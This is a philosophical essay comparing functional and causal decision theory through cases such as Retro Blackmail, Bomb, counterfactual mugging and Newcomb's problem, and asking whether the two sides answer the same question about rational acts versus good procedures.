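Changing is worse by $50r$. If the system is certain that the researcher will release the virus, it should be willing to give up almost \$50 million to avoid the change. Soares and Fallenstein give a figure of \$49 million.

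A follower of FDT reasons instead that the original code determines both what the system does now and what the researcher predicts it will do. If the code outputs "change and refuse", the researcher will foresee this and never release the virus, so the system will lose nothing. If it outputs "stay the same and pay", he will release the virus and the system will lose \$100 million.

The system couldn't avoid this problem by adopting son-of-CDT earlier, because no change made after it starts running can affect what someone learns from its original code. Soares and Fallenstein add that choosing policies before taking any observations into account isn't enough. A version of CDT that chose policies this way would refuse to pay an ordinary blackmailer but would still pay in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the system's choice and the researcher's model of that choice as independent. FDT avoids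 the loss by treating them as outputs of the same function.

MacAskill says global CDT "can get everything we want" without FDT's problems, but global CDT doesn't recommend the procedure whose followers do best against people with old information about them. A causal decision theorist can consistently accept this, but she can't claim that global CDT has all the advantages Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to FDT.

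### The worst of both worlds?

Bensinger complained that son-of-CDT combines the faults of both theories. Its followers get less utility than followers of FDT, and they violate Don't Make Things Worse. In the example with two predictors, suppose that both of Wednesday's boxes are transparent. A follower of son-of-CDT leaves \$1,000 behind even when she can see that both boxes are full. She also takes both of Monday's boxes and usually finds only \$1,000. Bensinger thought that anyone willing to give up the money on Wednesday might as well adopt FDT.

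Garfinkel answered that "less utility" is ambiguous. Son-of-CDT does best if one judges a procedure by what adopting it causes, and someone who accepts CDT as the standard for decisions has no reason to judge it any other way.

He also saw nothing especially ugly about son-of-CDT, and didn't think its ugliness would tell us much about whether CDT is the correct standard for acts. This seems right, since the best procedure may be complicated because the world is. But Bensinger's complaint has more force against someone who recommends global CDT for its results. Son-of-CDT isn't the procedure whose followers do best on average, so it's the wrong choice if that is the aim. If the aim is instead to have the procedure with the best effects, the success of FDT's followers is no longer the right measure.

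How often this matters depends on who has old information about the agent. The writer who devised Bomb\* argued in 2026 that it hardly matters for human beings, because they could commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. A prediction made before this commitment would affect them differently from followers of FDT only if the predictor distinguished people who would make the commitment from people who would adopt FDT. The two groups are so similar that it is hard to imagine anyone knowing a person's younger self well enough to tell them apart.

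Newcomb's problem only requires a predictor slightly better than chance, and such a predictor may be relying on crude clues, such as where a person grew up. In that case FDT would recommend taking both boxes, as son-of-CDT does. The argument is therefore plausible for most people, but it doesn't apply to the system in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher has its exact original code.

### A right procedure with the wrong output

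Global CDT also has a problem that arises even if every predictor examines the agent after she adopts her procedure. Suppose the hitchhiker has become someone who pays, and the driver has taken her home. According to global CDT, she has the right disposition, but paying is the wrong act. She can't satisfy both verdicts, because someone who reliably pays doesn't keep the money.

An opponent can use this to argue that global CDT is inconsistent. The argument assumes that if a person ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do the impossible. Global CDT implies that the hitchhiker ought to be someone who reliably pays and that she ought to keep her money. On these assumptions, she ought to do both, which is impossible.

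The same argument can be made against global utilitarianism, using cases of blameless wrongdoing such as Clare's, where the best motive leads to a wrong act. One can reply against either version that the first premise is false. In a global theory, "right" means only "ranked first among alternatives of the same kind". The cheapest flight may go to a different city from the cheapest hotel, so that no trip includes both, but it is not contradictory to call each the cheapest. MacAskill similarly rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" because, under global CDT, the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so nothing is both.

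This answers the charge of inconsistency, but an agent still has to choose a disposition and an act together. Before the driver arrives, the hitchhiker can compare the possible combinations. If the driver can reliably tell what she would do, she can be someone who pays, and live, or someone who doesn't, and stay in the desert. She can't be someone who pays and also keep the money, so the best combination available to her includes paying. A causal decision theorist will agree, but will point out that once the hitchhiker is home, she no longer has these combinations to choose from.

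The two verdicts also make her disposition harder to maintain. If she still judges her acts by CDT when she gets home, she has a reason to escape the disposition that saved her. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT follower, Fiona, who has no such reason when she receives a blackmail letter. She would not want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because she thinks that if FDT recommended doing that, blackmailers would target her more often and she would lose utility overall. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in this way in all fair problems.

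MacAskill could reply that the best disposition is like that of Railton's sophisticated consequentialist, who does not decide every act by calculating its consequences. A hitchhiker with this disposition would simply pay the driver. Global CDT would still imply that paying was a mistake, but she would be better off not checking whether it was.

### The output as a thing to evaluate

Global CDT applies to anything one can evaluate. Demski pointed out in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this includes the output of an algorithm on a given input. He found it confusing that MacAskill could accept so much of FDT's approach in his own proposal and still deny that there is any sensible way to understand the claim that FDT gets more utility. FDT can be understood as choosing the algorithm's output that maximises expected utility.

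Demski applied this to Bomb. He argued that global CDT itself ranks "Left" as the best output for the agent's algorithm when its input is a visible bomb. Changing the output would also change what the predictor's simulation does, and agents whose algorithm outputs "Left" do better in Bomb problems. He added that a global version of EDT gives the same ranking, because "Left" would be the best news about how such an agent will do. If he is right, global CDT implies that "Left" is the correct output and that taking the right-hand box is the correct act.

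This is stranger than a right disposition leading to a wrong act. A disposition can do good before the agent acts on it. The output "Left" and the act of taking the left box are much harder to separate, since the agent performs the act by carrying out that output. A defender of FDT can ask why the agent should follow the theory's ranking of acts when the same theory ranks the outputs in the opposite order.

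But Demski said that global CDT ranks "Left" first only insofar as a causal intervention on the algorithm's output also affects a predictor running the same algorithm. For a causal decision theorist, whether it does depends on the intervention. If an engineer makes the algorithm output "Left" before the predictor copies it, this causes the simulation to take Left, and CDT agrees that this is the better design. But if someone alters the computation in the agent's brain after she has seen the bomb, this can't affect a simulation that a long-dead predictor ran, and making her output "Left" would only kill her.

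FDT concerns a different change from either of these, a change in the function's output wherever anyone computes it. Nobody can cause that change by intervening at a particular time and place. A causal decision theorist can therefore deny that CDT can rank the output, understood in this way. She would then have to restrict MacAskill's definition, which covers everything one can evaluate, to things that someone could cause to be different. With that restriction, global CDT doesn't recommend "Left" to an agent who is already looking at the bomb. Demski's reply does show that the unrestricted definition allows FDT's ranking.

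### Counterfactual mugging

Before the driver met her, the hitchhiker could have become someone who pays. In *counterfactual mugging*, the agent may have no such opportunity. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives her \$10,000, provided he predicts that she would have given him \$100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for the \$100. She first hears of this arrangement when he tells her the coin has landed tails. She will never meet him again, and nobody else will ever learn what she does.

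If the predictor is always right, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. UDT therefore recommends paying, as does the version of FDT that selects policies. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, since she already knows how the coin landed. So does TDT, one of FDT's forerunners, although it takes account of the dependence between her choice and a prediction of it. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger gives TDT's failure in cases like this as the reason why FDT and UDT replaced it.

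Global CDT recommended the disposition to pay in the hitchhiker's case, but here it recommends neither the act nor the disposition. Before the toss, becoming someone who pays would have caused an expected gain of \$4,950, if the predictor was going to examine her afterwards. Once she knows the coin has landed tails, becoming such a person will cost her \$100 and gain her nothing. Any act, disposition or procedure she could now adopt is therefore better if it leads her to refuse.

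Bomb\*'s creator sees a more serious fault in global CDT than its lack of a single unifying idea. People can't form a separate disposition in advance for every strange situation, and when a new situation arises, it may be too late to form a useful disposition. The writer uses a version in which the coin is deterministic, so heads was never really possible. For example, the predictor could replace the toss with a question about whether some distant digit of π is even.

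A follower of global CDT can prepare for unfamiliar situations by adopting a general procedure early in life. Son-of-CDT will lead her to pay in a counterfactual mugging she never imagined, as long as she adopted it before she learned the result and before the predictor examined her. It will also lead her to pay when the mugging depends on a digit of π, if she didn't know the digit when she adopted the procedure. But son-of-CDT leads her to refuse if she already knew that the result would be unfavourable, or if she chooses a procedure only after the predictor has approached her.

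She may not regard this as a fault. The hitchhiker who pays has been rescued, and the gambler in Vaniver's example agreed to a bet before the coin landed. The agent in counterfactual mugging has agreed to nothing and received nothing, and paying will not bring her the \$10,000. Gauthier's later theory, which also treats the hitchhiker's case differently from Bomb, implies that the hitchhiker should pay and that this agent should keep her \$100.

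## Can functional decision theory be defended as a standard for acts?

Under global CDT, a hitchhiker who pays the driver has the right disposition but does the wrong thing. Defenders of FDT can accept the distinction between criteria and procedures and still deny that paying is wrong if they have a criterion for acts that supports paying. Garfinkel described one they could use, R_UDT, under which an act is rational only if the best procedure to follow over a lifetime would have selected it.

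Someone who openly accepts R_UDT isn't confusing acts with procedures, because she has a theory of how they are related, much as Hooker has a theory of how right acts relate to good rules. But a well-known objection to his theory also applies to hers.

### Is it rule-worship?

J. J. C. Smart and Philippa Foot accused rule-consequentialists of worshipping rules. If people adopt a rule because it produces good results, it seems superstitious to follow it when they know that breaking it would produce better results. A follower of R_UDT seems to make the same mistake when she faces two full boxes. Her procedure is meant to get her more of what she wants, yet she leaves \$1,000 behind to conform to it.

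In *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, Preston Greene and Ben Levinstein describe how rule-consequentialists have answered objections of this kind. Hooker says his theory's ultimate aim is to tie our moral convictions together and find impartially defensible rules, not to produce the most good, so it can consistently forbid an act that would do more good. This reply is of little use to defenders of FDT, because they defend it by how much utility its followers get and are willing to reject common convictions about particular cases.

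Richard Brandt answered that the best rules would include one about preventing disasters, which would override the others whenever following them would be disastrous. This works well if other people respond only to the general character of someone's rules. Friends will still trust a person who would break a promise to save a life. But the predictor in Bomb responds to the exception itself. An agent whose procedure is to avoid visible bombs will almost certainly find one and pay \$100, so the best procedure includes the exception only if burning to death is worse than losing \$10<sup>26</sup>.

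A defender of R_UDT can turn this into a better reply. A rule-worshipper follows a rule that is too crude for her situation, even though adding an exception would help her there and do no harm elsewhere. A procedure can have a different output for every situation, so the best one already contains every exception worth having. If nobody responds to what the agent would do, exceptions normally do no harm elsewhere, and R_UDT agrees with R_CDT. When a predictor is involved, the best procedure may lack an exception because having it would do more harm than good.

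This shows that R_UDT isn't superstitious, but it concerns the cost of being disposed to make an exception. An agent looking at a bomb wants to know the cost of making an exception now, which is \$100. The objection therefore still stands in exactly the cases where R_UDT and R_CDT disagree.

R_UDT also makes the rational act in one problem depend on which other problems the agent is likely to face. Schwarz illustrates this in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, but the demon puts a million in the opaque box only if she predicts that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone, including followers of FDT, should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the predictions are 99% accurate, the average winnings are as follows.

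| | In Newcomb's problem | In Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| People who would one-box in Newcomb's problem | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |
| People who would two-box in Newcomb's problem | \$11,000 | \$991,000 |

If an agent will face one of these problems in her life, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is the better procedure only if she is at least slightly more than 50% likely to face that problem. Schwarz doesn't think either problem is more far-fetched than the other. A commenter replied that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas demons who reward the untrustworthy are rare. Schwarz wondered how common Newcomb-like situations are, given how much people care about each other, integrity and doing the right thing. Even if the commenter is right, it is strange that an agent who knows she is facing Newcomb's problem should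 have to ask how common its opposite is.

### Testing theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, offers a criterion that avoids this result by selecting the most successful theory within a single problem. He compares decision theorists to pharmacologists, who give people a treatment, control for other influences and observe what happens to the disease. A decision theorist runs the same kind of test in a thought experiment, where the description of the problem determines the results.

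Greene sets three conditions for a proper test of a decision theory. The agents must have accurate beliefs, so that a theory doesn't do badly just because its followers are misinformed. Their ability to reason must be unlimited. The rewards must not depend on which theory an agent holds. Similarly, a flu treatment isn't ineffective just because someone has poisoned all the patients who received it.

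The result depends on what the experimenter varies. Greene uses James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her \$1,000. The Friday before, he deposited a million dollars in her account if he predicted that she would refuse the money. If the experimenter varies only her act and holds the deposit fixed, accepting always leaves her \$1,000 richer than refusing would. If the experimenter varies the decision theory she has been using since before Friday, she usually gets the million when she uses a theory on which she should refuse.

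Greene thinks someone who cares only about causes can accept both results. In his view, one-boxers and two-boxers who care about causes disagree about which experiment shows what is rational, and their dispute over the definition of expected utility is a distraction. His method also gives the usual answer in the smoking lesion problem, because neither a person's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion.

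He varies theories mainly because he thinks it would be odd if rationality were a hindrance. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can keep people from getting what they want. If we remove such differences, he suggests, the people who tend to do best should be the most rational. He concludes that the rational act in a problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best in that problem. This criterion recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and both in Newcomb's Revenge, however common each problem is.

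Greene had developed the idea at greater length in his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), where he compares his view with reliabilism about knowledge and belief. Reliabilists hold, roughly, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. Greene proposes that a decision is rational if it comes from a way of deciding that reliably produces what is valuable, given what the agent believes. He predicts that successful ways of deciding will spread over time because people who use other ways keep getting bad results, and he thinks we can explain this as an increase in rationality.

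Both comparisons help explain why someone might judge an act by what produced it, but they also suggest a limit to doing so. A trial may show that a drug helps most patients, but a doctor who learns that her patient is fatally allergic won't prescribe it. Someone who trusts a reliable clock should ignore it once she sees that it has stopped. Similarly, the agent in Bomb has learned that taking Left will kill her.

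Greene could answer that the doctor can make an exception without making the drug any less effective, whereas an agent disposed to avoid visible bombs is likely to find one. That is true, but it again concerns the harm of having an exception. To draw a conclusion about the act, he needs the claim that rationality is never a hindrance. A causal decision theorist can reply, as Gibbard and Harper do, that someone may reward irrationality. Greene's claim appeals to people who think of rationality as a capacity for getting good results, but those who think of it as responding correctly to one's present situation have less reason to accept it.

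Greene's argument also supports a weaker view than FDT. He starts each experiment when the agent can first adopt a decision theory. If a predictor acted before the agent was born, her theory can't have caused the prediction, and Greene says that such a case tests whatever created her, not her own rationality. FDT recommends one-boxing even then, as long as the prediction depends on her decision function.

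### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

According to some earlier theories, agents should keep to plans they had actually made. Greene discusses one by Edward McClennen, whose "resolute chooser" takes one box if she resolved to do so before the prediction. If she first hears about the prediction when the boxes are already in front of her, she has made no resolution and takes both. Meacham's cohesive decision theory removes this limitation by requiring her to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to, even if she never had the chance.

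Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable according to her initial beliefs rather than her present ones. He says that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the question assumes that his theory is false. If the question is why anyone should accept the theory, he answers that we are justified in accepting it to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct.

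This gives Meacham a reason to apply cohesive theory to acts, and the reason doesn't depend on how well the theory's followers do. But implausible recommendations then count against the theory. Its evidential version recommends taking Left in Bomb, because a strategy of taking Left almost always leads to an empty box. Anyone who finds that recommendation implausible has the same sort of evidence against cohesive theory that Meacham offers for it.

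Schwarz questions whether binding is relevant to free choices. He agrees that an agent who could bind herself to one-box before the prediction should do it. But binding turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. In his view, a rational agent may end up taking one box because she bound herself, but she can't rationally decide to take only one. He treats FDT and Meacham's theory as attempts to extend the benefits of binding to agents who aren't bound. If he is right about binding, its benefits don't show that someone who is still free to take both boxes should take only one.

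Greene has a more technical objection. Meacham allows both evidential and causal versions of his theory, and Greene thinks only a causal version gives the right answer in the smoking lesion problem. But the causal value of a one-boxing strategy depends on whether the prediction has happened yet. Meacham's preferred reading of "initial beliefs" is the beliefs an agent should have if she had no evidence at all, and such an agent wouldn't know what time it was. Let $t$ be her probability that she is living before the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth \$979,000 more if the prediction is still to come and \$1,000 less if it has already happened. She should therefore one-box if

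$$979{,}000\,t > 1{,}000\,(1-t), \quad \text{that is, if } \ t > \tfrac{1}{980}$$

If the opaque box could hold at most \$10,000, $t$ would have to be more than about 10%. Greene doubts that $t$ has a definite value, and he objects that the recommendation can change with such details even when one-boxers still do better. He suggests that FDT might solve the problem, since it evaluates the output of the agent's decision function regardless of when the prediction is made.

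### Keeping acts and changing what depends on them

FDT can also be a criterion for acts without first ranking procedures, dispositions or strategies. Bensinger told Garfinkel that researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute care mainly about the criterion of rightness. He said this was partly why they called the theory "functional" and not "algorithmic", since an agent can satisfy FDT whatever steps she takes to reach her decisions. On this reading, CDT and FDT are both standards for which act is rational, but they differ on which other facts depend on the act.

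Bensinger also argued that a last-minute change of mind doesn't let anyone escape the prediction, because it is part of the decision process that the predictor studies. Garfinkel wondered whether this meant that a one-boxer couldn't have done otherwise, in which case nobody could say that a two-boxer should have done otherwise. Bensinger said it didn't. He thought people still make decisions in a deterministic world, and claimed only that nobody can take both boxes and leave with \$1,001,000 if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, some people leave with that much.

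In *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein develop a theory of this kind for ethics, starting from the problem of free riders. If a person's vote almost certainly won't decide an election, an act-consequentialist who relies on CDT may conclude that that person should stay at home. Many people object by asking "What if everyone did that?" Rule-consequentialists try to address this objection by evaluating rules, but they then have to say how many people to imagine accepting them. Hooker chose 90% of the population, and admitted he was worried about what exactly an "overwhelming majority" is.

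Greene and Levinstein continue to evaluate acts by their expected consequences, and use FDT to calculate them. In their notation, the expected utility of an act $a$ is

$$EU_{\mathrm{FDT}}(a) = \sum_{s} P\big(\mathrm{MyAlg}(\text{input}) = a \hookrightarrow s\big)\cdot u(o(a,s))$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $o(a,s)$ is the outcome of doing $a$ in that state. The first term is the probability that the world would be in state $s$ if the agent's decision algorithm were to output $a$ given her present input.

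One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between two people called Aomame and Randolf. Each gets \$5 if both cooperate and \$1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets \$10 and the other gets nothing. Randolf decides at random whether to follow CDT or FDT. Suppose that he follows FDT with probability $q$, and that he then makes the same choice as Aomame. If he follows CDT, he defects. For Aomame, the expected values according to FDT are

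$$\text{cooperate: } \ q\times 5 + (1-q)\times 0 = 5q$$

$$\text{defect: } \ q\times 1 + (1-q)\times 1 = 1$$

so she should cooperate if $q$ is more than 1/5. CDT treats Randolf's choice as fixed, so it tells her to defect whatever $q$ is.

This calculation compares two acts that are open to Aomame now, and each act's score comes only from scenarios in which she performs it. It doesn't rank decision procedures or the dispositions she might have, so the charge that FDT confuses acts with procedures doesn't apply here. A causal decision theorist can still raise the separate objection that Randolf's choice doesn't depend on hers in any relevant way.

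A more complicated example shows how the theory handles changing circumstances. Umberto is deciding whether to have children. He thinks that about half the population decides as he does, and that there will be an environmental catastrophe if more than a third of those people have children. Suppose that 300 people decide as he does, that he knows how much each of them wants children, and that the theory gives the same answer to everyone who wants them at least as much as he does. If he ranks 80th in how much he wants children and the theory tells him to have them, 80 people will have them, which is safe. If he ranks 120th, 120 people will, which is more than a third, so he should not have any. An act-consequentialist who uses CDT would note that one more family makes almost no difference.

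Greene and Levinstein think this is closer to ordinary moral reasoning than asking which rules it would be best to teach the next generation. They also argue that their theory explains better than EDT why people want to do their part when they know others will. Suppose Molly is certain that her candidate's other supporters will vote. Her vote would then give her no further evidence about theirs, so according to EDT she should stay at home. According to FDT she should vote, because the theory takes into account what would happen if an algorithm like hers led people to stay at home.

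But people who disapprove of free riding may not be thinking about this sort of dependence. If Molly learned that the other voters make decisions completely differently from her, FDT might permit her to stay at home, but many people would think staying at home just as unfair as before. Greene and Levinstein could reply by counting more voters as similar to her. Their theory has an adjustable parameter, *sim*, which determines how alike two algorithms must be for one to vary with the other, and they say its value will depend partly on which verdicts one wants.

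That freedom may be an advantage in a moral theory meant to fit our convictions, but it is a serious weakness in a theory of rational choice, because a causal decision theorist could set the parameter so that nobody else's choices vary with the agent's. To show that Aomame is irrational if she defects, a defender of FDT needs an independent account of which choices depend on hers. Greene and Levinstein don't try to provide one. They use FDT to build a moral theory and leave the full defence of cooperating in such dilemmas to others.

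### Scoring an act by scenarios in which nobody performs it

Their formula runs into trouble when the agent's observations also depend on what she would do. In Blackmail, suppose that exposure would cost Donald \$100,000 and Stormy demands \$10,000. She blackmails half of the people who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse. The expected losses are

$$\text{pay: } \ 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 5{,}000$$

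$$\text{refuse: } \ 0.01 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

so refusing seems better. But in 99% of the scenarios behind the second figure, Stormy leaves Donald alone and he has nothing to refuse. In every scenario in which he does refuse, he loses \$100,000. The formula requires an outcome of refusing in a state where nobody has blackmailed him, and there is no such outcome.

Schwarz raised this problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if an agent should ask what would happen if she performed an act. FDT would then be a form of CDT with an unusual account of what would happen, and he wanted an argument for that account. If an agent can see that a box is empty and takes only that box, it is natural to say that she would get nothing. It is also trivially true that if Donald refused, he would be refusing. A theory that gives refusing a good score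 because of scenarios in which he doesn't refuse must be scoring something other than what would happen if he refused.

Schwarz recommended that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act. To evaluate an act $A$ in a decision problem, she should suppose that FDT recommends $A$ in that problem. In symbols,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{j} P\big(\mathrm{FDT}(\text{problem}) = A \hookrightarrow o_j\big)\cdot U(o_j)$$

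where $o_j$ is a possible outcome, whether or not anyone performs $A$ in it. The figures for Blackmail now make sense, because if FDT recommended refusing, Stormy would probably never make her demand. Parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper already describe the theory in this way, and it fits their own formula, which intervenes on the output of the decision function.

The restated theory is still a criterion for acts, since it classifies Donald's paying as rational or not. But it evaluates his refusal by what would follow from a fact about FDT, and most of what follows doesn't involve his refusing anything. In MacAskill's terms, the theory evaluates outputs directly and acts indirectly. The output "refuse" can affect Stormy's prediction even if Donald never hears from her, which counts against the reply a defender might insist on, that the output *is* the act. And someone who asks whether to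 pay a blackmailer is asking about something he will do after receiving the demand.

The restatement also brings back the problem of impossible suppositions, which Schwarz thinks is worse than defenders of FDT admit. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

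Schwarz adds that an agent who makes such a supposition while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. He therefore doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference.

In reply to this kind of worry, Greene and Levinstein argue that CDT also supposes impossible things, because imagining that the agent acts differently may involve a small miracle that breaks a law of nature. But supposing that a law of nature fails isn't contradictory, so CDT doesn't have the same difficulty.

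Schwarz asks why an agent couldn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses $A$ in the current problem. She would be supposing something possible, since such agents could exist. This proposal avoids the mathematics, but it evaluates the act by first considering what it would be like to have a certain disposition. That would make FDT much more like Gauthier's early theory, and its defenders would again have to explain why a good disposition makes an act rational.

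A defender who wants to avoid this dispute could consider only scenarios in which the agent has made her actual observation and performs the act. The resulting theory would still recommend taking one box when box B is opaque and cooperating with someone who reasons as she does. It would evaluate acts as directly as CDT does, so the charge wouldn't apply to it. But it would also recommend taking both transparent boxes, paying the blackmailer, keeping the driver's money once she is home and taking Right in Bomb. The defender would have to give up most of the recommendations that distinguish FDT from EDT.

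To keep those recommendations, a defender has to let an act's rationality depend on scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. R_UDT, Greene's criterion and the restated version of FDT all do this openly, so a defender can accept any of them without confusing acts with procedures. But defenders still need a reason to think that the best procedure, theory or output determines which act is rational. Greene's claim that rationality shouldn't be a hindrance is the best reason any of them has offered, but it gives a causal decision theorist who rejects it no independent reason to change her mind.

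## Are the two sides answering the same question?

William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* partly to understand why people in the rationalist community around LessWrong disagree with academic decision theorists. Earlier that year, the machine learning researcher Paul Christiano had told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he thought the two groups were largely interested in different questions and used words like "right" differently. If so, someone who calls it irrational to leave \$1,000 behind and someone who calls it rational may have little to disagree about.

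### How much of the dispute is about words?

In the interview, which a LessWrong user transcribed as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano separates two issues. One is whether to count only an act's causal effects or everything correlated with it. The other is whether to choose in light of what one has observed, as CDT and EDT recommend, or to follow the policy that looked best beforehand, as UDT does, an approach he calls *updateless*.

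Christiano thinks only the dispute about updatelessness is largely semantic. People who build AI systems want to know how a machine should make decisions, and he thinks nobody who thought carefully about this would build one that uses causal decision theory. Causal decision theorists would themselves advise against it because the consequences would be bad. Most of them would also agree that, if they could, they should stop doing what they call right. He concludes that the remaining disagreement is mainly about which questions are interesting and what "right" means.

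Updating doesn't explain why CDT and FDT differ on Newcomb's problem when box B is opaque. The agent sees nothing that tells her what is in the box, so whether she updates on her observations makes no difference. The two theories still recommend different choices because they differ on whether the prediction depends on her decision in a way that matters to what she should choose.

Christiano's diagnosis also seems incomplete for the transparent boxes. Imagine two people who have made no prior commitment and who each see two full boxes. They agree about how accurate the predictor is and how much each kind of agent wins on average. One takes both boxes, and the other leaves the one with the \$1,000. They would still act differently even if they stopped using the word "rational". They might have no fact to disagree about, but that would need a separate argument.

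Christiano does mention one possible disagreement about facts. If he were the hitchhiker standing at a cash machine in town, he would consider it possible that he existed only in the driver's imagination. People who think imagined agents might be conscious will find it easier to pay. But, as in Bomb, a causal decision theorist who took this possibility seriously could act on it too.

### Brains, machines and alphabetical order

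Ben Garfinkel also thinks the two groups usually ask different questions, but he denies that the difference is semantic. Academic decision theorists ask what makes a decision rational, while AI safety researchers mainly ask what sort of algorithm it would be rational to build. He compares talking about "using" CDT to talking about using deontology, the view that morality consists of duties. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares invited misunderstanding by presenting FDT to philosophers as a normative principle.

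Rob Bensinger replied that the question of what makes a decision good is the same for brains and machines. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, although people and calculators reach their answers differently. He also saw no deep difference between building a machine to make one's decisions and improving one's own reasoning to make better decisions later. Garfinkel agreed about brains and machines, but said he meant the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, which applies to both.

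Bensinger argued that philosophers rely on algorithms and performance too. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities, and Death is waiting in the one it predicted he would choose. Each choice gives him reason to prefer the other, and it's unclear what he should do under the traditional version of CDT. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius responded with step-by-step procedures. Bensinger added that philosophers object to simple EDT because it performs badly in the smoking lesion problem.

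The first example shows that a procedure can clarify what a criterion requires, which Garfinkel can accept. The second doesn't help Bensinger much. People who abstain in the smoking lesion problem are healthier on average, because fewer of them have the lesion. Philosophers who consider abstaining a mistake point out that it doesn't make anyone healthier, so they are judging the act by its effects rather than by how well the people who perform it do.

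A 2020 post, *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, accepts the procedural reading of FDT outright. It holds that decision theory is about what source code an agent should run, and that a causal decision theorist's mistake is being a causal decision theorist, not taking both boxes. One commenter defended the family of theories that includes FDT but rejected this account of them. The commenter said that the dispute is about which algorithm is normative, and that an agent who follows such a theory determines what her existing algorithm will output rather than choosing the algorithm.

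The commenter imagined Alpha, who examines agents' source code and rewards only those who pick the first option in alphabetical order because it comes first. An alphabetical algorithm would be the most useful one in that case, but the commenter called it irrational. So this defender of FDT, like Garfinkel and MacAskill, distinguishes having a useful procedure from being rational.

In another of the commenter's examples, someone learns without warning that she will get \$1 million if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that she would raise her hand now. She will get \$1,000 if she keeps her hand still. The commenter thinks she should raise her hand, since this settles a fact about the past without changing anything in it. Under CDT, she should keep it still, because nothing she does now can affect the past. The two sides disagree about what she should do, even though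 she has no opportunity to choose a procedure.

### What if no criterion is correct?

The charge against FDT assumes that there is a fact about which acts are rational. Garfinkel's *Realism and Rationality* (2019) discusses whether such facts exist. He calls the view that there are some things we should do or think *realism*, and its denial *anti-realism*. He finds realism suspicious, partly because it is hard to see why evolution would have given people accurate intuitions about what they should do. But he is sympathetic to it and reasons as a realist in practice.

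If anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct. Many people in the rationalist community call themselves anti-realists, so Garfinkel was puzzled that they argue about which theory is correct. He compares them to an atheist who enthusiastically follows debates about which god is real. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a post he cites, accepts the anti-realist conclusion and argues that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better.

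On this view, critics can't say that FDT recommends irrational acts or that CDT may be the true account of rational acts, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't say that FDT is the correct theory of rational choice. People can still compare how well algorithms perform if they specify a measure.

Garfinkel thinks the choice of measure largely determines the winner. In the prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, with MacAskill's payoffs, we have to imagine one player with a different algorithm to find the better one for her, and we can do this in two ways.

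| What we imagine | Her payoff if her algorithm cooperates | Her payoff if her algorithm defects |
|---|---|---|
| Only her algorithm varies, and the other player cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| Only her algorithm varies, and the other player defects | 0 | 1 |
| Both players' algorithms vary together | 2 | 1 |

Defecting does better if only her algorithm varies, and cooperating does better if both vary. Garfinkel sees no way to go further than listing different ways of imagining the change and noting which algorithm does best under each.

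A defender of FDT might try to make the question factual by defining a rational act as one that the most successful procedure selects. An example from Garfinkel, based on an argument of Derek Parfit's, shows what is wrong with such definitions. The devil offers a dying man a one in a trillion chance of a prize in exchange for a year of torture. The prize is a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The expected pleasure exactly balances the torture, so the lollipop gives the offer a slightly positive expected value. One decision theorist tells the man to accept, and another, who thinks it is reasonable to avoid risk, tells him to refuse.

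If "should" simply meant "maximises expected utility", the first theorist's advice would be trivially true and the second's obviously false, but they seem to disagree about something more than that. Defining "rational" in terms of successful procedures would likewise imply that two-boxers misuse the word. For the same reason, a causal decision theorist can't settle the dispute by definition either.

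The first commenter on Garfinkel's post thought that many everyday concepts turn out to be two concepts. In most places, it does little harm to treat magnetic north as true north, but in Greenland the two differ. "Rational" may be similar. The act with the best effects is usually also the act that the best policy selects, but the two differ when someone predicts what we will do. A traveller in Greenland who knows about both norths can choose between them according to where she wants to go. An agent facing two full boxes can't do the same so easily, because both theories are meant to tell her how to get what she wants.

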